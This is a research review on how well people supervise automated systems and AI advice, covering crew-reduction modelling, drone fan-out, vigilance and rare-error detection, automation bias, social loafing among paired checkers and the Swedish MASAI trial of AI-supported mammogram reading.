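Much of the research on smaller naval teams used simulated operators. Such models can test dozens of crew sizes in an afternoon, but their results depend on what the modellers assume people can do. In one set of runs described by Freeman and colleagues, teams of five or more worked faster than the existing team of eight once the software had redistributed their tasks. Four operators matched eight only when the modellers also raised the workload each person could handle. They tried increases of up to 30 per cent, which could stand for greater expertise or better equipment. A designer can use the model to estimate how much help four people would need, but not to check whether a real console provides it.

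Another modelling study tested the watchstation's task manager, software that monitored every aircraft, applied the rules of engagement and listed the queries and warnings that were due. Tests with people had been inconclusive because experienced crews went back to their usual chain of command instead of using the software as intended. Santoro and Kieras (2005), in *A Comparison of Air Defense Warfare Task Performance*, therefore compared simulated teams. Teams with the task manager made all 12 required queries, after an average delay of four to five minutes, while teams without it made 67 to 75 per cent, after six to seven minutes.

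Teams with the task manager issued all ten warnings, but only half were on time when the simulated operator had to wait for a commander's instruction. This is a trade-off for a small crew, since a second person's approval can catch an error but takes time. Santoro and Kieras suggest that the software might replace much of the talk within a team and perhaps one of its members. But their simulated operators always drew correct conclusions from the information they had, and they looked for work only in the task list. If the software fails to list a dangerous aircraft, a person who works the same way will miss it too.

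Lewis (1996), in *Personnel Performance Workload Modeling for a Reduced Manned Bridge*, modelled moment-to-moment workload on a destroyer's bridge as the ship entered San Diego harbour. When Lewis cut the bridge team from nine people to three, with little automation, the sailor who recorded bearings took over five other jobs, and that sailor's peak score on a workload index rose from just over 50 to more than 130. With more automation, the three-person team's bearing recorder peaked at about 10. The officer in charge peaked at about 20 with the full team, 75 with three people and little automation, and below 20 with three people and more automation. The peak of 75 came near a turn, when a small boat got in the way. When Lewis added 48 hours of fatigue to the three-person team with little automation, the bearing recorder's score reached nearly 250.

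No sailors took part in these runs, and the low scores with automation follow largely from the assumption that equipment would take over the tasks. Lewis describes earlier Navy trials of smaller bridge teams at sea. In 1972 and 1973, 17 ships tested new procedures and off-the-shelf equipment, such as autopilots and collision-avoidance systems, with the goal of reducing the bridge watch to five people, or ten on an aircraft carrier. The trials ended with recommendations of eight or nine, or 18 on a carrier, compared with official crews of 14 to 16, or nearly 30 on a carrier. The equipment and procedures had removed a lot of work, but less than the planners had hoped.

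### One person supervising many vehicles

Crew reduction can also mean giving one operator more vehicles. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out, the largest number of vehicles that one person can keep working:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the vehicle's situation and give it new instructions. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is 90/30 + 1 = 4. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to attend to three others before returning to it.

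The operator may also lose time waiting for a video link to load or remembering what the drone was doing. If this adds 15 seconds to each interaction, fan-out falls to 90/45 + 1 = 3. A slow connection can therefore reduce capacity as much as a large difference in skill.

Fan-out is an upper limit and a poor target for staffing. In the first example, an operator with four drones spends 30 seconds on each in every two-minute cycle, so utilisation is 1. That schedule works only if the drones need help one at a time. If requests arrive at random, the queue formula gives an infinite backlog. With three drones, utilisation would fall to 0.75, leaving 30 seconds in each cycle for unexpected problems.

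Better autonomy raises the limit by lengthening neglect time. If each drone could fly alone for three minutes, fan-out would rise to seven. But with the operator checking each drone less often, a fault that set off no alarm could go unnoticed for three minutes instead of 90 seconds. The extra capacity is safe only if the drone can detect its own faults or nothing serious can happen in that time.

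Operators in the Tomahawk experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe had to make decisions about individual missiles, but one person can supervise far more machines by commanding them in groups. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises in which one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots. The commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, exceeded the overload threshold only about 3 per cent of the time. The commander gave instructions to groups and left the details to software, so adding a robot to a group added little work. However, the commander could not examine each robot's choices, which matters a great deal when the swarm is choosing targets, though it may hardly matter when mapping a building.

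Reports from Ukraine describe much smaller groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate attacks, typically with three drones. A crew of three ran an operation that would otherwise have needed nine people, but that still leaves one person for each drone. Crew members can divide planning, navigation and control among themselves and question one another, which a lone operator of three drones could not do.

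The fan-out formula assumes that the operator has no other job, but pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft are also flying their own. In a demonstration over Nevada in October 2025, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed one uncrewed MQ-20 jet from a tablet in the cockpit. If flying took half of a pilot's time, the limit of four vehicles in the first example would fall to two, before allowing for the effort of switching between tasks. In combat, the pilot's own aircraft and the uncrewed ones are also likely to need attention at the same time.

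### Quiet hours and busy minutes

Average workload can look comfortable while the busiest periods are unmanageable. Suppose an operator handles 15 recommendations an hour at two minutes each. Utilisation is 0.5 and the average wait is two minutes. If 6 of the same 30 recommendations arrive in the first hour and 24 in the second, average utilisation over the two hours is still 0.5. But if each hour is long enough for the queue formula to apply, the average wait is 30 seconds in the first hour and eight minutes in the second. Because most recommendations arrive in the busy hour, the average wait over all of them is 6.5 minutes.

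Cummings and colleagues note that in military work, long inactive periods tend to give way to short bursts of urgent decisions. Supervising several drones takes little effort while they cruise or loiter, but much more during the approach and attack. If all the drones reach their targets together, the operator's workload peaks when a wrong decision would do the most harm. Staggering the attacks would spread the workload without adding crew, though it might give the enemy more warning.

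A burst of information can also stop people from finding the one fact they need. Cummings and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and operators received hundreds of alarms in a very short time. The operators settled on several wrong explanations, ignored evidence that did not fit, and made the damage worse. An average over the whole shift would have shown nothing unusual until the last part.

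Automation can widen the gap in workload between quiet and busy periods. Martin and colleagues point out that the easiest tasks to automate are routine ones, which were never much of a burden. Badly designed automation therefore removes work from periods that were already quiet and leaves people with the hard cases, plus the work of monitoring the software. If the crew has been cut to match the quiet periods, fewer people are available to handle the hard cases.

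Too little work also harms performance. Apart from the vigilance decrement, an operator with nothing to do has less reason to look at the screen and may lose track of the situation. When something happens, the operator must work out what is going on before deciding whether the machine is right. An extra minute is harmless if the decision can wait, but a Patriot crew in automatic mode may have only about 15 seconds to reject an engagement.

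This makes spare time hard to defend in a budget. To a manager, an operator who is busy 40 per cent of the time seems to have room for another console or three more drones. In the queue example, that spare time keeps the average wait to 1.3 minutes. The operator could use some of it for work that can be dropped at once, such as reviewing earlier decisions or practising for failures. Software that takes on more of the work as demand rises could also help, if it detects the change in time. Without such measures, a crew large enough for the worst ten minutes of a watch will have little to do for most of the other hours except watch for machine errors.

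## Watching a machine that is usually right

A person who watches a reliable machine for errors may wait hours or weeks to see one. Psychologists studied this kind of work long before modern decision aids existed, and most of their findings are discouraging. People detect less as a watch goes on, and they miss a larger share of rare problems than of common ones. They also do worse when they have other work to do at the same time. Yet people with a good aid often do better overall than people without one, so these findings don't by themselves justify removing the aid.

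### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his best-known laboratory test, observers watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. They reported fewer as the watch went on, and the decline was clear after the first half hour.

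Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's work. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance. Telling observers how well they were doing had the same effect, but urging them to be especially attentive did nothing. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

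Psychologists still disagree about what gets worse during a watch. It may be sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from background noise, or the criterion, how much evidence an observer wants before reporting a signal. In the 1960s one pair of researchers found that only the criterion changed, while another pair, using a different test, found that sensitivity fell. Observers may also stop attending to the display, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer display should help an operator whose sensitivity has fallen, and a lower penalty for false alarms should help one who has become too cautious, but neither will do much for an operator who has stopped paying attention.

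The vigilance decrement in Mackworth's clock test is better evidence about management by exception than about management by consent. A Patriot operator in automatic mode manages by exception, waiting for a rare event that demands a quick response, much as Mackworth's observers did. Under management by consent, the operator must answer each recommendation before the system acts, and so is more likely to misjudge a recommendation than to overlook it.

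### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. When researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent in a mock baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity alone has raised miss rates from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent across a wide range of tasks. Professional radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern to novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

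The main cause appears to be a stricter criterion, meaning that people who seldom find a target want stronger evidence before they report one. They may also stop searching sooner. Figures from *EduPanel* (2026) help to show why this is a reasonable response to experience. The study asked experts to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. If a checker with the same rates reviewed 1,000 outputs from a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, they would object to about 9 of the 20 errors and to 98 correct outputs, so more than nine in ten objections would be mistaken. If the system were wrong 30 per cent of the time, about two in three objections would be right. A checker who learns that objections are usually mistaken has good reason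 to make fewer of them, and will then catch fewer errors.

Mackworth's observers did better when they knew how they were doing, but feedback can also make people more reluctant to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which this happened when people received feedback after every case, nearly all of it confirming that no target had been there. In some of these experiments, the reluctance disappeared when the researchers withheld feedback. An operator who is correctly told every day that the machine was right may likewise be learning not to object.

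Adding checkers does not always help. In an experiment described in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more than half of the targets when targets appeared in 10 per cent of the images. Combining several people's judgments raised the miss rate. For example, if three people decide by majority and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of missing a target, the majority will miss it about 65 per cent of the time.

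### Complacency and competing tasks

Researchers call it complacency when people don't sufficiently check an automated process that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 by having people monitor an automated system while they did other tasks by hand. The participants often missed the automation's failures, especially when its reliability had stayed constant. They detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

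A busy operator has to choose where to look, and checking a system that is nearly always right seldom turns up anything, so failing to check it is not necessarily laziness. Drivers face the same choice. According to the 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, drivers busy with other tasks have poorer situation awareness with automation than when driving manually.

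Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe earlier experiments in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed it, depending on the experiment. Most of those who did so had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail.

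However, people who checked did not always catch the aid's errors. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, some people saw the contradictory reading and discounted it, and others appeared to look at it without taking it in. A log showing that an operator opened the right page is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the recommendation.

### The same events with and without an aid

These findings don't show whether people would have caught the problems without an aid. Skitka tested that directly in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA. Eighty students worked alone on a simplified flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half without. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The eight trials lasted just over an hour in total and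 included 100 events that required a response.

The aid announced events and gave participants instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka warned participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the gauges and map were always right, so they had the evidence to catch every error.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
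|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid failed to flag | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No directives |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People without the aid caught 97 per cent of the six unflagged events, while people with it caught 59 per cent. (Skitka's discussion gives 65 per cent, which does not match the average.) Nearly a quarter of the aided participants followed all six wrong directives, and only one person followed none. The aided group still did better overall, because they gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

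Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake does. If every error matters equally, removing the aid would make performance worse. But if errors on the 12 events where the aid failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as ordinary errors, the students would have done better without it. The figure is rough because Skitka scored the six unflagged events leniently, counting any response as a catch, even if the student pressed the wrong button. The point still applies to air defence, where a good aid may prevent many small delays and missed reports, but a single wrong identification can lead a crew to shoot down an airliner.

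On average, the participants underestimated the aid, thinking it flagged about 81 per cent of events when it actually flagged 94 per cent. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Warning people that a system is imperfect may therefore do little if the work still lets them treat monitoring as the system's job.

The aid did not make the work feel easier either, as both groups gave similar ratings for difficulty and effort. The aided group was also no better at the joystick task. An aid can make people more accurate without freeing them to do someone else's job, which is a reason for caution when planning to remove a post.

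Skitka's participants were students with nothing at stake, and they saw 12 machine failures in about an hour. A military operator has far more training but may see one failure in months. Training should help the operator catch failures, but their rarity should make them easier to miss, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Do more capable aids fail worse?

Skitka compared an aid with no aid, but designers often have to choose between degrees of automation. An aid that recommends an action, for example, has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses the problem. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves routine work but makes the consequences worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.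 Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared two or more degrees of automation.

The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Across 16 studies, routine performance improved with more automation, with an average correlation of 0.51. In the nine studies that measured how well people did a task by hand after the automation had broken down completely, the average correlation was −0.34, meaning that people who had worked with more automation tended to do worse. The trade-off was sharpest in six studies that compared aids for analysing information with aids that also chose an action. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and in those two the correlation with the degree of automation was −0.90.

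Taking over after a breakdown also differs from rejecting bad advice, because a breakdown is usually obvious, while a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one. The meta-analysis grouped failures to reject wrong advice with other signs of poor situation awareness. Of 11 studies of these signs, five found that more automation reduced situation awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

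Results also differ between individual experiments. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, pilots did better with either one when it was right and worse when it was wrong, but wrong information did more damage with the aid that gave recommendations. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment with 56 engineering students, automation bias was no stronger with the more automated aids. In another study, people spent more time checking an aid that would act unless they vetoed it than one that only made recommendations. The veto aid gave them a fixed period to check, so the extra care may have come from the time limit.

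The sharpest criticism, from Jamieson and Skraaning, is that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. Their table shows little sign of the trade-off in those four. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. More automation improved the crews' situation awareness, and the researchers did not find the expected harm when something failed.

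Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure in the nuclear experiment was a stuck valve in the simulated plant, not a fault in the software guiding the operators. A working aid should help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also object that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings were at the time. These are strong objections to using the experiment as evidence about wrong advice, but they don't make up for the missing studies of professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that how far the effect applies to real work is still an open question.

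A more accurate aid could still lead to fewer accidents, even if people caught a smaller share of its errors. If an aid made 20 errors and people caught 60 per cent of them, 8 would get through. If a more accurate aid made 10 errors and people caught only 40 per cent, 6 would get through. The meta-analysis does not show that more accurate aids are worse, because it compared aids that did more of the work with aids that did less, not aids with different error rates.

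### Checking current AI

Recent experiments have replaced gauges with the kind of AI advice people now use at work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The code was correct on two tasks, failed a visible test on two, and passed the test despite a hidden defect on the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

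Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had actually performed. The share of defects fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though practice may explain some of the gain.

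A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a machine's occasional obvious mistakes will not keep its supervisor alert for long.

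Doctors also follow wrong advice, even when trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which physicians could consult a language model's suggestions on six cases and were free to reject them. Those who received correct suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent on diagnostic accuracy, while those who received deliberate errors on three of the cases averaged 73.3 per cent. Because this compares bad advice with good advice, it does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

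Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

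The benefits of correct advice can still outweigh the harm from wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would improve accuracy overall if the AI was right more than about 26 per cent of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold would be about 42 per cent. Answering first may have limited the harm by giving people their own judgment to compare with the AI's.

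In the trials with programmers, physicians and radiologists, the AI was wrong far more often than an organisation would normally accept. The programmers saw faulty code in two of every three tasks. Research on rare targets suggests that people would catch a smaller share of the errors if the AI made fewer of them, but the trials did not test this by varying the error rate.

### What a smaller crew changes

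A smaller crew most directly reduces the time each operator gets away from the screen. Suppose someone must watch the screen at all times, and operators take turns of half an hour. With three operators, each gets an hour off between turns. With two, each gets half an hour, which was enough to restore detection in Mackworth's test. A single operator gets no break. On this reasoning, going from two people to one does much more harm than going from three to two. But if operators spend their breaks making repairs or answering the radio instead of resting, having a second person may help less than the schedule suggests.

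Crew reduction is also likely to weaken monitoring by giving the remaining operator extra tasks. If the operator takes over the radio when a colleague leaves, for example, monitoring is no longer their only task. In the 1993 experiment, people detected failures well when they only had to monitor, but often missed them when they had other tasks too. The experiment did not involve removing anyone from a crew, so applying the result to a ship or a command post is an inference. The size of the effect would depend on how much attention the new task needs and whether the operator can interrupt it.

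A smaller crew may also have less time for each check. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. These figures suggest that a schedule based on how long people take when they notice nothing will be too tight when something is wrong. They do not show that five more minutes would have been enough to deal with the defect in the other tasks, because part of the difference must be the time it took to fix the defect after finding it.

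The 1993 results suggest that the operator should catch more errors over a short period if software takes over the competing tasks. Mackworth's results suggest that an operator who only monitors will start to miss things over a long watch. A single operator would then need both less competing work and regular relief, and relief requires a second qualified person. A long run without errors can make that person look unnecessary, even though that is when the operator is most likely to miss the next error.

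## Whether a second person catches the machine's mistakes

Organisations often guard against human error by having two people check the same thing. Two radiologists read one mammogram, two nurses work out one dose, and two pilots watch one autopilot. Removing one person reduces safety a great deal if the second catches most of what the first misses, but much less if both tend to miss the same errors. Experiments have produced both results. The difference seems to depend on what the second person can see, what else that person has to do, and whether anyone will find out who did the checking.

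### The independence assumption

Suppose two people each miss 20 per cent of a machine's wrong recommendations, and either of them can block a recommendation. If their misses are independent, so that an error missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the errors. A third such person would reduce that to 0.8 per cent.

If the second person actually checks only half the cases, and catches 80 per cent of the errors in those, that person misses 60 per cent of errors overall. The pair then misses 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent, three times as many as two independent checkers would miss.

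A pair can catch fewer errors than expected even if both people check every recommendation. Suppose that 10 of every 100 wrong recommendations look right to anyone using the display, because one faulty sensor feeds everything on it. Each person misses those 10 and another 10 of the remaining 90, still 20 per cent. Together they miss all of the first 10 but only about one of the other 90, or about 11 per cent in total. A third person at the same display would hardly help, but telephoning someone with a different sensor might.

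How well a pair performs also depends on whether one or both of them must object to stop the machine. If both must object, the pair lets through 36 per cent of errors, because an error gets through when either person misses it. That is worse than one person alone. If either can stop the machine, the pair raises more false alarms. Two people who each wrongly object to 5 per cent of correct recommendations will together object to nearly 10 per cent.

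Cymek (2024) points out in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people who know a colleague is doing the same task are rarely independent. Some try harder and others ease off. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) describe a calculation by Scott Sagan that assumes each added person makes individuals about 15 per cent less reliable. Two or three people still do better than one in this calculation, but a larger crew eventually does worse.

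### Pairs and individuals in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether two people make fewer omission and commission errors than one. Skitka's report to NASA describes the experiment in detail. It used the simplified flight simulator from Skitka's comparison of students with and without an aid. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "pilot" worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped monitor the displays and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

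Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all crews, the average crew missed 1.85 of six events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If each person had erred at those rates, independently of any partner, pairs would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. A study of 96 crews should have detected a gap that large, but it could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an error per crew. The result is therefore good evidence that partners' errors weren't independent, but it doesn't prove that the co-pilots were useless.

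The division of labour may explain part of the result. A co-pilot who noticed a problem could not press the button and had to tell the pilot. Multiplication also took time away from watching the gauges. Real crews often work similarly, because few employers pay a second person only to watch.

NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots, who made these errors too. But Skitka notes that the study had only two-person crews. It therefore shows that two trained pilots can be misled together, but it doesn't show whether they are misled as often as one pilot would be. Cymek and colleagues count the pilot research among the studies that found no obvious benefit from teams, but that comparison depends on solo pilots from other experiments.

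One such experiment, by Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998), tried to make pilots feel accountable for their performance. The attempt had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable regardless of the attempt double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if an airline tried to instil the feeling. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that never appeared. A colleague who asks such a pilot what the instruments showed, instead of looking at them, could get a sincere but false answer.

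### What training changed

The student experiment also tested two remedies. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, which made no difference. Each crew received one of three kinds of training. The usual training told students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a stricter version told them that they must. A third version also explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

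| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told they must check and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third compared with the usual training. Ordering students to check had no reliable effect by itself. Even the best-trained group followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, and none of the training reduced omission errors.

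This difference probably arises because a wrong instruction gives people a cue to check. Someone who has learned to distrust the instructions can check each one against the gauge. When the aid misses an event, there is no cue, so the person has to keep scanning all the displays, which is the work the aid was supposed to reduce.

A second person might help most by pointing out contrary evidence to the first. In a written exercise, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how often each source was right and had to choose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that many commission errors happen because nobody looks at the gauges. But Skitka told the students about the conflict.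 In the earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system, some people saw a contradictory reading and discounted it.

### Why people check less with a partner

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. In a group, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the work duplicates a colleague's, and when the colleague is good at it. Checking a reliable machine alongside a competent partner can meet all three conditions.

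Cymek and colleagues measured the effect with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored software that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two raw readings. Half believed they shared the monitoring with the person at the next workstation. These participants could not talk to that person and knew only the team's result would count.

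Over about 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85 each. Pairs together covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as often as the solo participants and chosen their checks independently, they would have covered about 137. The pairs had a clear lead only in the first eight minutes or so. After that, people working alone checked a little more often and people with partners a little less.

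The software never failed in that experiment, so it measured how much people checked but not whether they caught errors. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports a similar test with 46 people in which the software did fail. People with a partner checked less than those working alone and were more likely to miss the failures. A third group also had partners but expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report back on it, and they loafed less.

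*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports a similar pattern in two later experiments. People who worked in pairs and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When they expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. Since the task was the same, the drop in checking seems to have been due more to motivation than ability. Individual feedback differs from telling people each time the machine is right, which can make them more reluctant to object.

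### When a second check works

Loafing is not inevitable, and a visibly fallible colleague may keep people more alert than an excellent one. In 2007 Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues found that people with a partner checked less. Their research also dealt with social compensation, the extra effort people make when a partner performs poorly. Cymek describes an experiment on checking documents in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In another study, some inspectors of metal parts were told that their partner was highly experienced, but then saw that the partner had found only 66 per cent of the flaws. They searched as well as inspectors who had not been told this about their partner.

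Cymek also tested inspectors who had no other task. They searched blurred images, modelled on mammograms, for a rare target letter. In one experiment, partners could not see each other's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first, but the researcher had scripted them. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped. The table compares both experiments with the 2016 chemical-plant study.

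| | One person alone | Each member of a pair | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses fully checked, with other tasks to do | 78% | 59% | 87% |
| Rare targets found, partner's marks hidden | 40% | First 50%, second 46% | 71% |
| Rare targets found after the partner's marks stopped | 36% | First 44%, second 34% | 67% |

With the marks hidden, pairs found slightly more than the 64 per cent expected of two independent people who each found 40 per cent. They also raised about twice as many false alarms, though both numbers were very small. With the marks visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors 8.9, but the second inspectors were not significantly quicker than people working alone. Each group had only about 20 people. The computers were not connected, so the pair scores combine the results of people who never worked together.

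The competing tasks may explain why loafing did so much harm in the chemical plant. In earlier experiments that Cymek reviews, people who were also busy with other work checked much less once they had seen that a partner was reliable, but not when the partner's results were hidden. Even where the second person loafed, the pairs found more defects than one person did. A separate second opinion therefore appears to be worth having if the person giving it has enough time, but it can lose much of its value if that person is busy or starts from a colleague's answer.

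The reliable partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and missed the last 5. Students checking after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and took their time, so the students with the robot had probably looked at some defects without noticing them.

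The robot was still useful. After both it and the student had checked, fewer than 2 of the 96 defects were left. If people working alone had missed the other defects at the same rate as those five, they would have missed about 15. People did pay less attention, but the effect was much smaller than the robot's contribution. The same comparison is the argument for replacing one of two human checkers with software.

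### One radiologist instead of two

The best evidence that AI can take over a second checker's work comes from MASAI, a trial in Swedish breast-cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in this programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to that procedure or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for the riskier examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

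About 90 per cent of the examinations in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is roughly 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that the reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, without a significant increase in false positives. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion*.

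A higher detection rate does not prove that screening has improved, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published those results in January 2026:

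| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore met its goal, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, so it may partly reflect the detection of harmless cancers. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) considers the benefit genuine because most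 of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

On this evidence, the AI-supported programme did at least roughly as well as two radiologists on the most important measure, with little more than half the reading. Keeping a second reader for every woman merely because two people sound safer than one would be hard to defend. However, the main results measure how well the whole programme performed, not how often a lone radiologist overruled a wrong score. The programme could perform very well even if radiologists seldom caught the software's mistakes.

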